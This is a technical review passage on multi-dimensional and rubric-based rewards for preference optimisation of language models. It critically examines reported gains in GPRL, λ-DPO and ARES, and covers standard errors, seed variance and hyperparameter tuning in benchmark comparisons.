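They tested λ-DPO on six sets of questions with known answers, including MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MathQA, and not on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench. The results therefore don't depend on a judge, but they also say little about the quality of longer answers. Average accuracy rose for all four models:

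| | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 43.7 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 36.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.2 | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

An experiment with the smallest model separates the effect of using more answers from that of using more aspects. When Sun, Wang and colleagues trained it with all the weight on one aspect at a time, it averaged between 45.5 and 45.8. With equal weights on all four aspects, it averaged 46.2. DPO scored 43.7, so the listwise loss with a single aspect accounts for 72% to 82% of the improvement over DPO. The four single-aspect averages differ by at most 0.3 points, as one would expect if UltraFeedback's aspects mostly agree.

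The remaining gain of 0.5 to 0.7 points comes from one test, WSC273, which has 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. The equal mixture scored 75.1% on it and the single aspects between 70.3% and 71.1%, a difference of 11 to 13 questions. On the other five tests together, the mixture averaged 40.5%, slightly below each of the single aspects (40.6% to 40.7%). It scored higher on MMLU but more than three points lower on ARC, a set of school science questions.

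Sun, Wang and colleagues raised the average further, from 46.2 to 46.8, by choosing the weights with a model of how they affect downstream accuracy. Most of this gain came from ARC, where the score rose to 48.8, about what each aspect had reached on its own.

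## Do multi-dimensional rewards help in online reinforcement learning?

Multi-dimensional rewards have helped in published experiments, though often by less than the headline figures. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL) reports one of the largest gains, 14.59 points over a scalar run on length-controlled AlpacaEval. That gain shrinks by about 4 points without the step that puts GPRL's dimensions on a common scale. Rewards built from a list of criteria have also beaten a single holistic score on the same data by two to three points on average, but most of that gain comes from one benchmark.

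### One step of online training

GPRL and many rubric methods build on GRPO. At each step, the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, a reward model or a judge scores them, and the update reinforces those with a positive advantage, meaning a score above the group's average. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 give advantages of about −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 20, 40, 40 and 60 give the same advantages, so only the relative spacing within the group matters. The update then tries to increase

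$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio by more than $\epsilon$, often 0.2, in one update. The last term penalises distance from the reference policy.

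A program can score answers to a maths problem by checking the final result. Open-ended questions need a learned reward model or a judge, whose mistakes the policy can exploit. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scalar reward makes this exploitation worse, because training concentrates on whichever quality the score is most sensitive to.

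### The general preference model

GPRL takes its reward from a general preference model (GPM), a design that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer one number. A GPM gives it $k$ pairs of numbers, and each pair is its position in one "subspace". If answer $i$ has the pair $(a_i, b_i)$ in subspace $l$ and answer $j$ has $(a_j, b_j)$, then

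$$s_l(y_i, y_j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(y_i \succ y_j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\, s_l(y_i, y_j)\Big)$$

where $s_l$ is the score of answer $i$ against answer $j$ in that subspace and $\lambda_l$ is the subspace's weight.

With one subspace and $b = 1$ for every answer, the score is $a_i - a_j$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If $b$ can vary, even one subspace can represent circular preferences. For example, three answers can be equally spaced around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). A then scores 0.87 against B, as does B against C and C against A. With a weight of 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time.

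A GPM learns from ordinary preference pairs with one verdict each, and training determines what each subspace captures, so the subspaces don't correspond to aspects that annotators scored. Umer and colleagues trained a GPM with three subspaces on Skywork-Reward, a public collection of preference pairs. They describe the subspaces as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but report no test of these descriptions. GPRL is therefore multi-dimensional in its reward model and in part of its update, but not in its training labels. Its comparison with a scalar reward is fairer in one respect, because both reward models learned from the same verdicts.

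Zhang and colleagues found that GPMs beat Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, and that most of the improvement came with the first subspace. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the Bradley–Terry model scored 90.6, a GPM with one subspace 91.4, and a GPM with three 91.9. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the scores were 74.9, 80.3 and 82.3. On four datasets of circular preferences that they built from UltraFeedback, the GPM predicted every test comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. The test comparisons came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the result shows that a GPM can represent cycles, but is little evidence of how often they occur in ordinary preferences.

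### The same kind of model in SPPO and GPO

Before GPRL, Zhang and colleagues used GPMs in two iterative methods, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and their own general preference optimisation (GPO). In both, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the preference model compares each answer with the others. Training then raises or lowers an answer's log-probability according to its average result in these comparisons. The policy writes new answers only after it has trained on the whole batch.

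SPPO uses the average probability of winning, which lies between 0 and 1, while GPO uses the average underlying score, which has a wider range. Both methods reduce the GPM's subspaces to one number per answer before the update.

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 23.07. After three rounds, the results were as follows, with 2B and 8B referring to the size of the preference model:

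| | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Raw, Bradley–Terry | Raw, GPM | Length, Bradley–Terry | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

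In all four cases, the GPM raised the raw win rate, lowered the length-controlled one and made answers 17% to 65% longer. The earlier rounds look similar. Across all three rounds, the GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two.

Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw win rates and conclude that GPMs may improve alignment, but the length-controlled scores are evidence against this. Those scores suggest that the judge preferred the GPM-trained policies largely because their responses were longer, and that a more expressive reward model doesn't by itself produce a better policy.

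### How GPRL uses the subspaces

GPRL keeps the subspaces separate for longer than GPO does. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a frozen GPM compares each with the other seven in every subspace. The average of these comparisons is the answer's raw score $\hat{s}_l^{(i)}$ in subspace $l$. GPRL normalises the raw scores within each subspace and then adds them up:

$$A^{(i)} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\, \frac{\hat{s}_l^{(i)} - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

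where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the group's mean and standard deviation in that subspace. GDPO does the same with separate rewards. The total then takes the place of the ordinary advantage in GRPO.

Umer and colleagues describe the weights $\lambda_l$ as varying with the prompt, so that accuracy could get more weight on a factual question. But in their listed settings for the main experiments, every subspace has a weight of 1 and the component that reads the prompt is switched off. The main results therefore come from an equally weighted sum, apart from any changes made by the drift controller, GPRL's other component.

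The drift controller watches for training that concentrates on one subspace. It measures each subspace's share $\alpha_l$ of the total variance in the raw scores and compares the current shares with those at the start:

$$D(t) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \alpha_l^{(t)} \log \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

If three subspaces start with equal shares, this drift reaches the controller's threshold of 0.2 when one grows to about 65% and the other two shrink equally. Above the threshold, the controller gives less weight to subspaces whose share has grown, gives more to the others, and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

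### What GPRL gained

The main experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and train for three passes through prompts from UltraFeedback. The scalar run uses GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model the same size as the GPM.

| | SimPO | Scalar GRPO, 8B | GPRL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 44.70 | 41.92 | 56.51 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 40.50 | 40.51 | 48.33 |
| Answer length | 1,825 | 1,893 | 1,600 |
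| MT-Bench | 8.03 | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 37.05 | 35.41 | 37.98 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | 9.57 | 8.62 | 11.15 |

GPRL also has the highest score on Arena-Hard v2, where every method scores close to zero. Its lead is much larger on length-controlled AlpacaEval than elsewhere. On raw win rate, GPRL leads the scalar run by 7.82 points, and its 48.33 is almost the same as the 48.25 of GPO with the 2B GPM. But GPO's answers were 61% longer, so GPRL leads it by almost 19 points when length is controlled.

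The baselines come from more than one experiment. The AlpacaEval figures for SPPO and GPO match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last digit, so Umer and colleagues evidently copied them. They don't state whether they reran DPO and SimPO. All four win rates in those rows end in zero (40.30 and 37.90 for DPO, 44.70 and 40.50 for SimPO), which is consistent with copying from a table that gives one decimal place. WildBench's creators also reported 44.7 in 2024 for a SimPO-trained version of the same model. The original SimPO paper is a likely source, but this evidence isn't conclusive. The comparison with scalar GRPO is more informative, because Umer and colleagues trained both policies themselves.

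GPRL was also tried on three stronger starting models, without a scalar GRPO run for any of them. With Gemma-2-9B-it, GPRL scored 74.31 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with a published score of 72.4 for SimPO on the same model. This 1.9-point difference is far smaller than the 11.8-point difference between GPRL and SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Where the 14.59 points come from

Umer and colleagues repeated the training with fewer subspaces and without the controller. Their length-controlled scores divide the gap into three parts:

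| | 2B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar GRPO with a Bradley–Terry model | 39.87 | 41.92 |
| GPRL with one subspace | 39.92 (+0.05) | 44.21 (+2.29) |
| GPRL with three subspaces, no controller | 47.13 (+7.21) | 52.84 (+8.63) |
| GPRL with three subspaces and controller | 51.08 (+3.95) | 56.51 (+3.67) |

The first step, replacing the reward model, adds little. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper reports the 8B scalar run as 41.92 in one place and 43.18 in another. Most of the gap comes from increasing the number of subspaces from one to three. A fourth subspace doesn't help (56.18), and six do slightly worse (55.74).

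However, the jump from one to three subspaces doesn't show that keeping them separate in the update is what helps. A better test is the run in which Umer and colleagues normalised all three subspaces together, with one mean $\mu$ and one standard deviation $\sigma$. With equal weights, the total advantage in that run is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{s}_l^{(i)} - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{S_i - k\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat{s}_l^{(i)}$$

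Here $k\mu$ is the group's average of $S_i$. Apart from a scale factor for each prompt, this is ordinary GRPO with the summed score $S_i$ as a scalar reward. The run scored 52.34, against 56.51 with separate normalisation, so scaling the subspaces separately added 4.17 points. The summed-score run, which still used the three-subspace model and the controller, scored 10.42 points higher than the Bradley–Terry run.

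It isn't clear why that summed score is so much better. In the RewardBench tests by Zhang and colleagues, going from one subspace to three improved an 8B model's accuracy by only half a point. In GPRL, the same change raised the policy's win rate by 12.30 points, or by 8.13 with joint normalisation. GPO also trained on a summed GPM score, but scored below its Bradley–Terry counterpart. Online sampling may explain the difference, but with a Bradley–Terry reward, online GRPO scored only 1.55 points higher than GPO.

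The controller's contribution is puzzling too. It acts only when drift exceeds 0.2, yet after three epochs without it, drift was 0.11 in the 8B run and 0.18 in the 2B run. Unless drift had passed that threshold earlier in training, the controller would have had nothing to correct. After two epochs, when drift was 0.04, the 8B run without the controller scored higher, at 55.92 against 53.96. The controller's benefit is clearer after five epochs, when the run with it still scored 56.47 and the run without it had fallen to 47.82.

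The gap between the two runs depends on which checkpoints are compared. Umer and colleagues report that the scalar run peaked before the third epoch and then got worse, but they give only its third-epoch score. GPRL was within half a point of its peak at that stage, so comparing the best checkpoint of each run would give a smaller gap than 14.59 points. The scalar run also had a fixed penalty for deviating from the reference policy, whereas the controller could increase GPRL's penalty up to twentyfold. A scalar run with an adjustable penalty might have stayed near its peak for longer.

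### Does a sum of dimensions resist exploitation?

Umer and colleagues also compare, in theory, a policy that exploits a single subspace with a more balanced policy that does better in all the others. They prove that the balanced policy gets the higher total advantage if its weighted lead in the other subspaces is larger than its weighted deficit in the exploited one.

With any weighted sum of rewards, an answer that exploits one reward scores below a balanced answer only if its weighted gain on that reward is smaller than its weighted losses on the others. For example, if every weight is 1, a balanced answer with normalised scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1.5. An exploiting answer with scores of 1.8, −0.4 and −0.4 has a total of 1.0 and loses. If its best score rises to 2.4, its total becomes 1.6 and it wins.

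The proof then compares GPRL with GRPO using a scalar reward that scores the exploiting policy higher, so GRPO always reinforces the exploit. This assumes that the scalar reward already ranks the two policies wrongly. A scalar reward equal to GPRL's weighted sum would favour the balanced policy under the same condition, and GPRL's own total is already such a scalar when it enters the update. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect several dimensions to resist exploitation better than a well-chosen scalar.

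Separate normalisation prevents a subspace from dominating the total merely because its raw scores vary more, since no answer in a group of eight can score more than about 2.5 in any subspace. Without it, answers grew from 1,600 to 2,104, which fits Umer and colleagues' explanation that a length-related subspace had come to dominate. But separate normalisation also gives a subspace in which the eight answers barely differ as much influence as the others, even if the differences are noise. Umer and colleagues suggest that this is why using more than three subspaces didn't help.

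The drift measure also needs more than one dimension, since a scalar reward has no shares to compare. But all the subspaces belong to one model trained on one set of verdicts. If the model overrates confident answers in every subspace, a policy can exploit the error without changing the shares.

### Rubric rewards against one holistic score

With a rubric reward, a judge scores the answer on each criterion in a written list, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The criteria have names, unlike a GPM's subspaces, and they can differ from prompt to prompt.

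In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with a holistic score on the same training prompts. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. Around a quarter of the criteria are penalties. In one medical rubric, an answer earns 10 points for identifying the virus HSV-1 and loses 10 for omitting the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine.

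They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO under four kinds of reward. The first was an overall score from a holistic judge, which had no rubric or reference answer. The second used a general rubric that applied the same criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, to every question. The third used question-specific rubrics from the generated data, and the fourth measured similarity to the reference answer.

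| | Holistic judge | General rubric | Question-specific rubric | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.36 | 49.01 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 85.97 | 86.05 | 86.96 | 85.67 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 33.54 | 34.76 | 34.76 | 29.88 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 62.16 | 61.90 | 63.16 | 61.40 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 44.43 | 45.97 | 41.45 | 50.13 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 38.84 | 39.19 | 38.24 | 37.12 |
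| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.20 | 45.66 | 54.88 | 10.54 |
| Average | 49.53 | 51.79 | 52.69 | 46.25 |

On average, the question-specific rubrics beat the holistic judge by 3.16 points, but IFEval accounts for 94% of this lead. IFEval tests whether answers obey explicit constraints on, for example, format, length or keywords, and these are easy to list as criteria. Without IFEval, the averages are 52.08 for the holistic judge, 52.81 for the general rubric and 52.32 for the question-specific rubrics.

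Li, Bao and colleagues present healthcare as one of the areas where their method helps most, with a gain of 6.4 points on HealthBench over further pretraining on the same documents. The holistic judge produced a larger gain of 9.4 points. The rubrics therefore don't explain the medical improvement, which may come from the questions or from reinforcement learning itself.

The general rubric allows a more direct comparison of several criteria with one score, because it adds no information about the individual question. It beat the holistic judge on six of the seven benchmarks and by 2.26 points on average. Most of that lead again came from IFEval.

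In both rubric runs, GRPO received a single number for each answer. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this about their own method and explain why a rubric could still help. One reason is partial credit, since an answer that meets two criteria out of five scores higher than one that meets none. The other is that errors in the judge's marks partly cancel out. If the marks have independent errors with variance $\tau^2$, the weighted average has an error variance of

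$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. Five equal weights give $M_{\text{eff}} = 5$, while weights of 10, 8, 2, 2 and 2 give only 3.3. The benefit shrinks if the judge makes related mistakes on several criteria, which is likely when one model marks them all.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics from scientific documents. Its score on new rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, and its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 25.2% to 33.9%. They did not also train the model with a holistic score, so these results show that rubric training works but not that it works better than training with a scalar judge.

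### Fixed, alternating and generated weights

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid combining rewards with fixed weights in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They sort HealthBench's expert-written criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction-following, context awareness and communication quality. Their method, ARL-RR, trains on one class per epoch and then moves to the next. The baseline uses a fixed weighted average of all the criteria in every epoch.

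They trained four sizes of Qwen3 on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and tested them on the other 1,000. Each score is an average over five runs:

| | Fixed weighted average | ARL-RR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but consistent. With the 4B model, ARL-RR's training steps take less than half as long because the judge is given fewer criteria at a time. The same judge, Qwen3-32B, provided the training rewards and graded the test answers.

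Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to variance. They prove that, if the classes have equal variance and aren't perfectly correlated, a weighted average of their scores varies less than the scores for any single class. In their measurements, the fixed average had a variance of 0.10 across the answers to a prompt, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the individual classes. They argue that the lower variance makes it harder to tell good answers from mediocre ones.

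This explanation is incomplete. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so halving the spread of all the scores doesn't change the advantages. The effect of averaging depends on whether the variation it removes was useful information or noise. Bhattarai and colleagues consider averaging a benefit because they assume that much of this variation is noise in the judge's marks.

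ARL-RR also changes how much each class counts. In the fixed average, classes with more points have more influence, whereas alternation gives every class an equal share of the epochs. A fixed average with equal weights for the five classes would separate the effect of alternation from the effect of the changed weights, but the baselines don't include one. In each epoch, ARL-RR still trains on a scalar, the weighted average of the criteria in the active class.

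The order of the classes matters at least as much as alternating between them. With Qwen3-4B, five random orders averaged 0.712. Lan and colleagues then tried each class on part of the data before every epoch and trained on the most promising one. The best version of this search reached 0.746. It used each class three times in 15 epochs, so the improvement came from the order alone.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights on reward dimensions should vary from task to task. They trained agents, models that act through external tools, on four dimensions: safe tool choice, safe tool inputs, a safe final response, and helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote criteria for each task, and programs checked most of them. GRPO then used a weighted average of the dimension scores as its reward.

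One version used fixed weights, and the other had a language model choose new weights for every task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights across three models, and usefulness differed by at most one point in either direction. Tailoring the weights to the task therefore brought no measurable benefit.

Loye and colleagues also trained with a scalar reward, a separate safety model's verdict on whether each attempt was safe. For Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% before training to 26.0% with this verdict and 15.9% with the rubric, at nearly equal usefulness. For Qwen3-14B, the failure rates were much closer, at 27.7% with the verdict and 24.8% with the rubric. The two rewards differ in more than their number of dimensions, because only the rubric includes checks written for the particular task.

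Training online mattered more than the kind of reward. Loye and colleagues used the rubric to rank answers from the untrained Qwen3-8B, then ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The failure rate fell only to 37.6%, and usefulness dropped from 83.7 to 60.7.

They also removed one dimension at a time from the reward for Qwen3-8B. Removing response safety lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing tool safety lowered it by 5.7. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8. The choice of dimensions thus affected the policy far more than the choice between fixed and generated weights.

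## Could the gain be chance or unequal tuning?

The smallest gains could easily be chance. 2D-DPO leads its one-aspect version by about half a point. Confirming a lead that small would take more than 10,000 prompts, but AlpacaEval has 805 and Arena-Hard v0.1 has 500. GPRL's lead of 14.59 points over a scalar run is far too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but the comparison uses only one training run of each kind. Unequal tuning can explain larger gains than the choice of prompts can, because scores depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

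### The standard error of a win rate

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of what users might ask. Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give the same policy a somewhat different win rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If a policy wins a share $p$ of its comparisons and every verdict is a plain win or loss, a single verdict has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $n$, so

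$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 30%, close to 2D-DPO's scores, the standard error is 1.6 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 2.0 points on Arena-Hard's 500. A 95% interval therefore extends 3.2 points either way on AlpacaEval and 4.0 on Arena-Hard.

AlpacaEval's standard errors are slightly smaller than the formula gives, because its judge returns a probability and probabilities vary less than wins and losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of 1.18 points for a raw win rate of 20.0%, where the formula gives 1.41. The standard error for the same policy's length-controlled win rate is 0.85.

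Arena-Hard's published intervals, about two points either way for 2D-DPO, are also narrower than the formula suggests. They are probably too narrow, because resampling verdicts one by one treats the judge's two verdicts on each prompt as independent, when they tend to agree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy of resampling whole questions. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen an interval of two points either way to between 3.3 and 5 points either way.

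### Comparing two policies on the same prompts

The standard error of a difference depends on whether the two policies answered the same prompts. If they answered different ones, one policy may simply have had the easier set. On shared prompts, much of that luck cancels out. For two policies with win rates near $p$,

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question for this reason, instead of comparing two averages.

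*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks for coding, maths and other tasks. On many of these benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. The correlation may well be higher for two policies trained from the same starting model.

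The table below applies the formula at a win rate of 30%. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference of half a point 80% of the time. This requires the difference to be 2.8 standard errors, with 1.96 to reach the usual 5% threshold and another 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time.

| Correlation between the two policies | Standard error, 805 prompts | Standard error, 500 prompts | Prompts needed for half a point |
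|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different prompts) | 2.3 | 2.9 | 132,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 66,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 26,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 13,000 |

2D-DPO's lead over 1D-DPO, the version trained on helpfulness alone, is 0.44 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Qwen2 and 0.28 with Llama-3. On Arena-Hard, the leads are 0.5 and 0.3 points. None of these leads reaches one standard error in the table, even at a correlation of 0.9. The length-controlled win rate has a smaller standard error. If it were 0.8 points per policy, with a correlation of 0.9, the larger AlpacaEval lead would be about 1.2 standard errors, still well short of 1.96.

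More answers per prompt would also help, because part of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. Wang estimates that a paired test on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, can detect differences of about 8 points with single answers and 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged. A similar improvement on AlpacaEval would reduce the standard error to between 0.4 and 0.8 points, which is still too large to confirm a lead of 0.44.

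Repeating a test on the same prompts can't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Every repetition will show the same two-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

GPRL's lead of 14.59 points is clearly more than prompt noise, since it is almost six standard errors even without adjusting for shared prompts. 2D-DPO leads ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard by 0.9 and 1.1 points with its two main starting models, and each lead is only about half a standard error by Wang's rule of thumb. λ-DPO's gain from mixing aspects comes from 11 to 13 extra correct answers, which is 1.5 to 1.8 standard errors and also below 1.96.

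### Scores near zero

On Arena-Hard v2, GPRL scored 1.3% and the scalar run 0.8%. With 500 prompts, that is equivalent to 6.5 wins against 4, though the actual number of prompts behind the difference may vary because Arena-Hard doesn't weight all verdicts equally. The standard errors are about 0.5 and 0.4 points, roughly as large as the 0.5-point lead.

The wins would not confirm GPRL's lead even in the most favourable arrangement, where GPRL won every prompt that the scalar run won, plus three more. If the two policies were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of those three prompts, and one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time.

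Umer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the starting model's weakness on hard prompts, and write that they are testing the order of the methods rather than their absolute scores. But the order is especially uncertain when scores are near zero. The other methods in their table score between 0.8 and 1.0, so the result on a single prompt could change the order of most of them. They name GPT-4-0314 as the anchor, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training scored 20.6 against that model on the older prompts. They more likely used o3-mini, the much stronger anchor that v2.0 prescribes for hard prompts.

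A floor like this can also hide real improvements. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a step from 0.8% to 1.3% is as large a gain in strength as a step from 50% to 62%. If GPRL is that much better, an anchor of similar strength would show it clearly. The Arena-Hard v2 result is weak evidence in either direction, so the case for GPRL depends on its scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WildBench.

Scores are also compressed near the top of the scale. Gorbatovski and colleagues used eight methods to train models on summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of 500 comparisons, too narrow a range to rank them.

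### Variation between training runs

A benchmark's standard error applies to a single trained policy. Repeating the training with another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, produces a different policy with a different score.

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built OXRL, a framework that runs 51 training algorithms with the same code, data and optimiser. In the largest experiment, Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 versions of DPO, including the original, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Li measured accuracy on 1,319 new GSM8K problems.

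Li made nineteen comparisons with ordinary DPO. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the usual 5% threshold would give a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points above DPO's average of 49.8% (p = 0.013). SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

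The variants may differ in quality even though none won by a significant margin. Li gives the experiment's sensitivity as about one point, but DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five seeds, a variant with the same spread would need a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Such an experiment would not detect gains of the size reported for 2D-DPO.

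The seeds also didn't work as intended. A bug kept the seed from changing the order of the training data, and 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical losses under all five seeds. Yet the reported accuracies vary between seeds for all 20, which is hard to reconcile with identical training. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 1.5B | 7B, strict marking | 7B, lenient marking |
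|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers only | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

In this rerun, IPO's worst seed (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%), so some changes to the loss probably matter. KTO's three seeds ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%, a spread of more than four points from chance alone. DPO varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Even if chat scores varied that little between runs, detecting a true half-point difference would take more than 20 training runs per method. Li, He and colleagues report only one score for each method and starting model.

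The ranking of the methods changed with model size. The headline figures at both 1.5B and 7B use strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Under strict marking, training on correct answers alone fell from first place at 1.5B to last at 7B, and SimPO rose from last to first. Lenient marking, which looks for the number anywhere in the text, puts DPO first at 7B and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's rise to first place depended on formatting. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Li compared both kinds of training on a 3B model and found little difference.

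OXRL tested mathematics, not open-ended chat, and its results depended heavily on the type of maths. Among the five methods that Li tested on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, accuracy differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH. None of the 20 versions learned from separate aspect scores. The study is useful here mainly because it shows how much seeds, model size and marking rules can change a ranking.

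### How much tuning changes the score

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how tuning affects results on chat benchmarks. They trained five sizes of Qwen3 with DPO at many combinations of $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For the 4B model, the best and worst of 16 combinations differed by 295 Elo points, so the best model would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons. The best DPO model scored 176 points above the starting model, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons. The worst combinations left the model weaker than before DPO.

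A baseline that uses settings from another study may be far from its best, even if those settings worked well there. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring model sizes, and that settings didn't carry over reliably from one preference dataset to another. The loss on held-out preference pairs was also a poor guide for choosing settings. For the 0.6B model, the combination with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores.

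Giving every method the same settings isn't a fair test either. Li, He and colleagues write that they tuned each method for its best performance, but they list $\beta = 0.2$ for every method. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so it works with much smaller numbers than DPO and needs a larger $\beta$. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched values of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, but 2.5, 5 and 10 for SimPO. They suggest that earlier studies underestimated the importance of tuning and may have reported weak baselines as a result. A $\beta$ that was too small may also explain SimPO's poor result in OXRL, where Li set it to 0.1.

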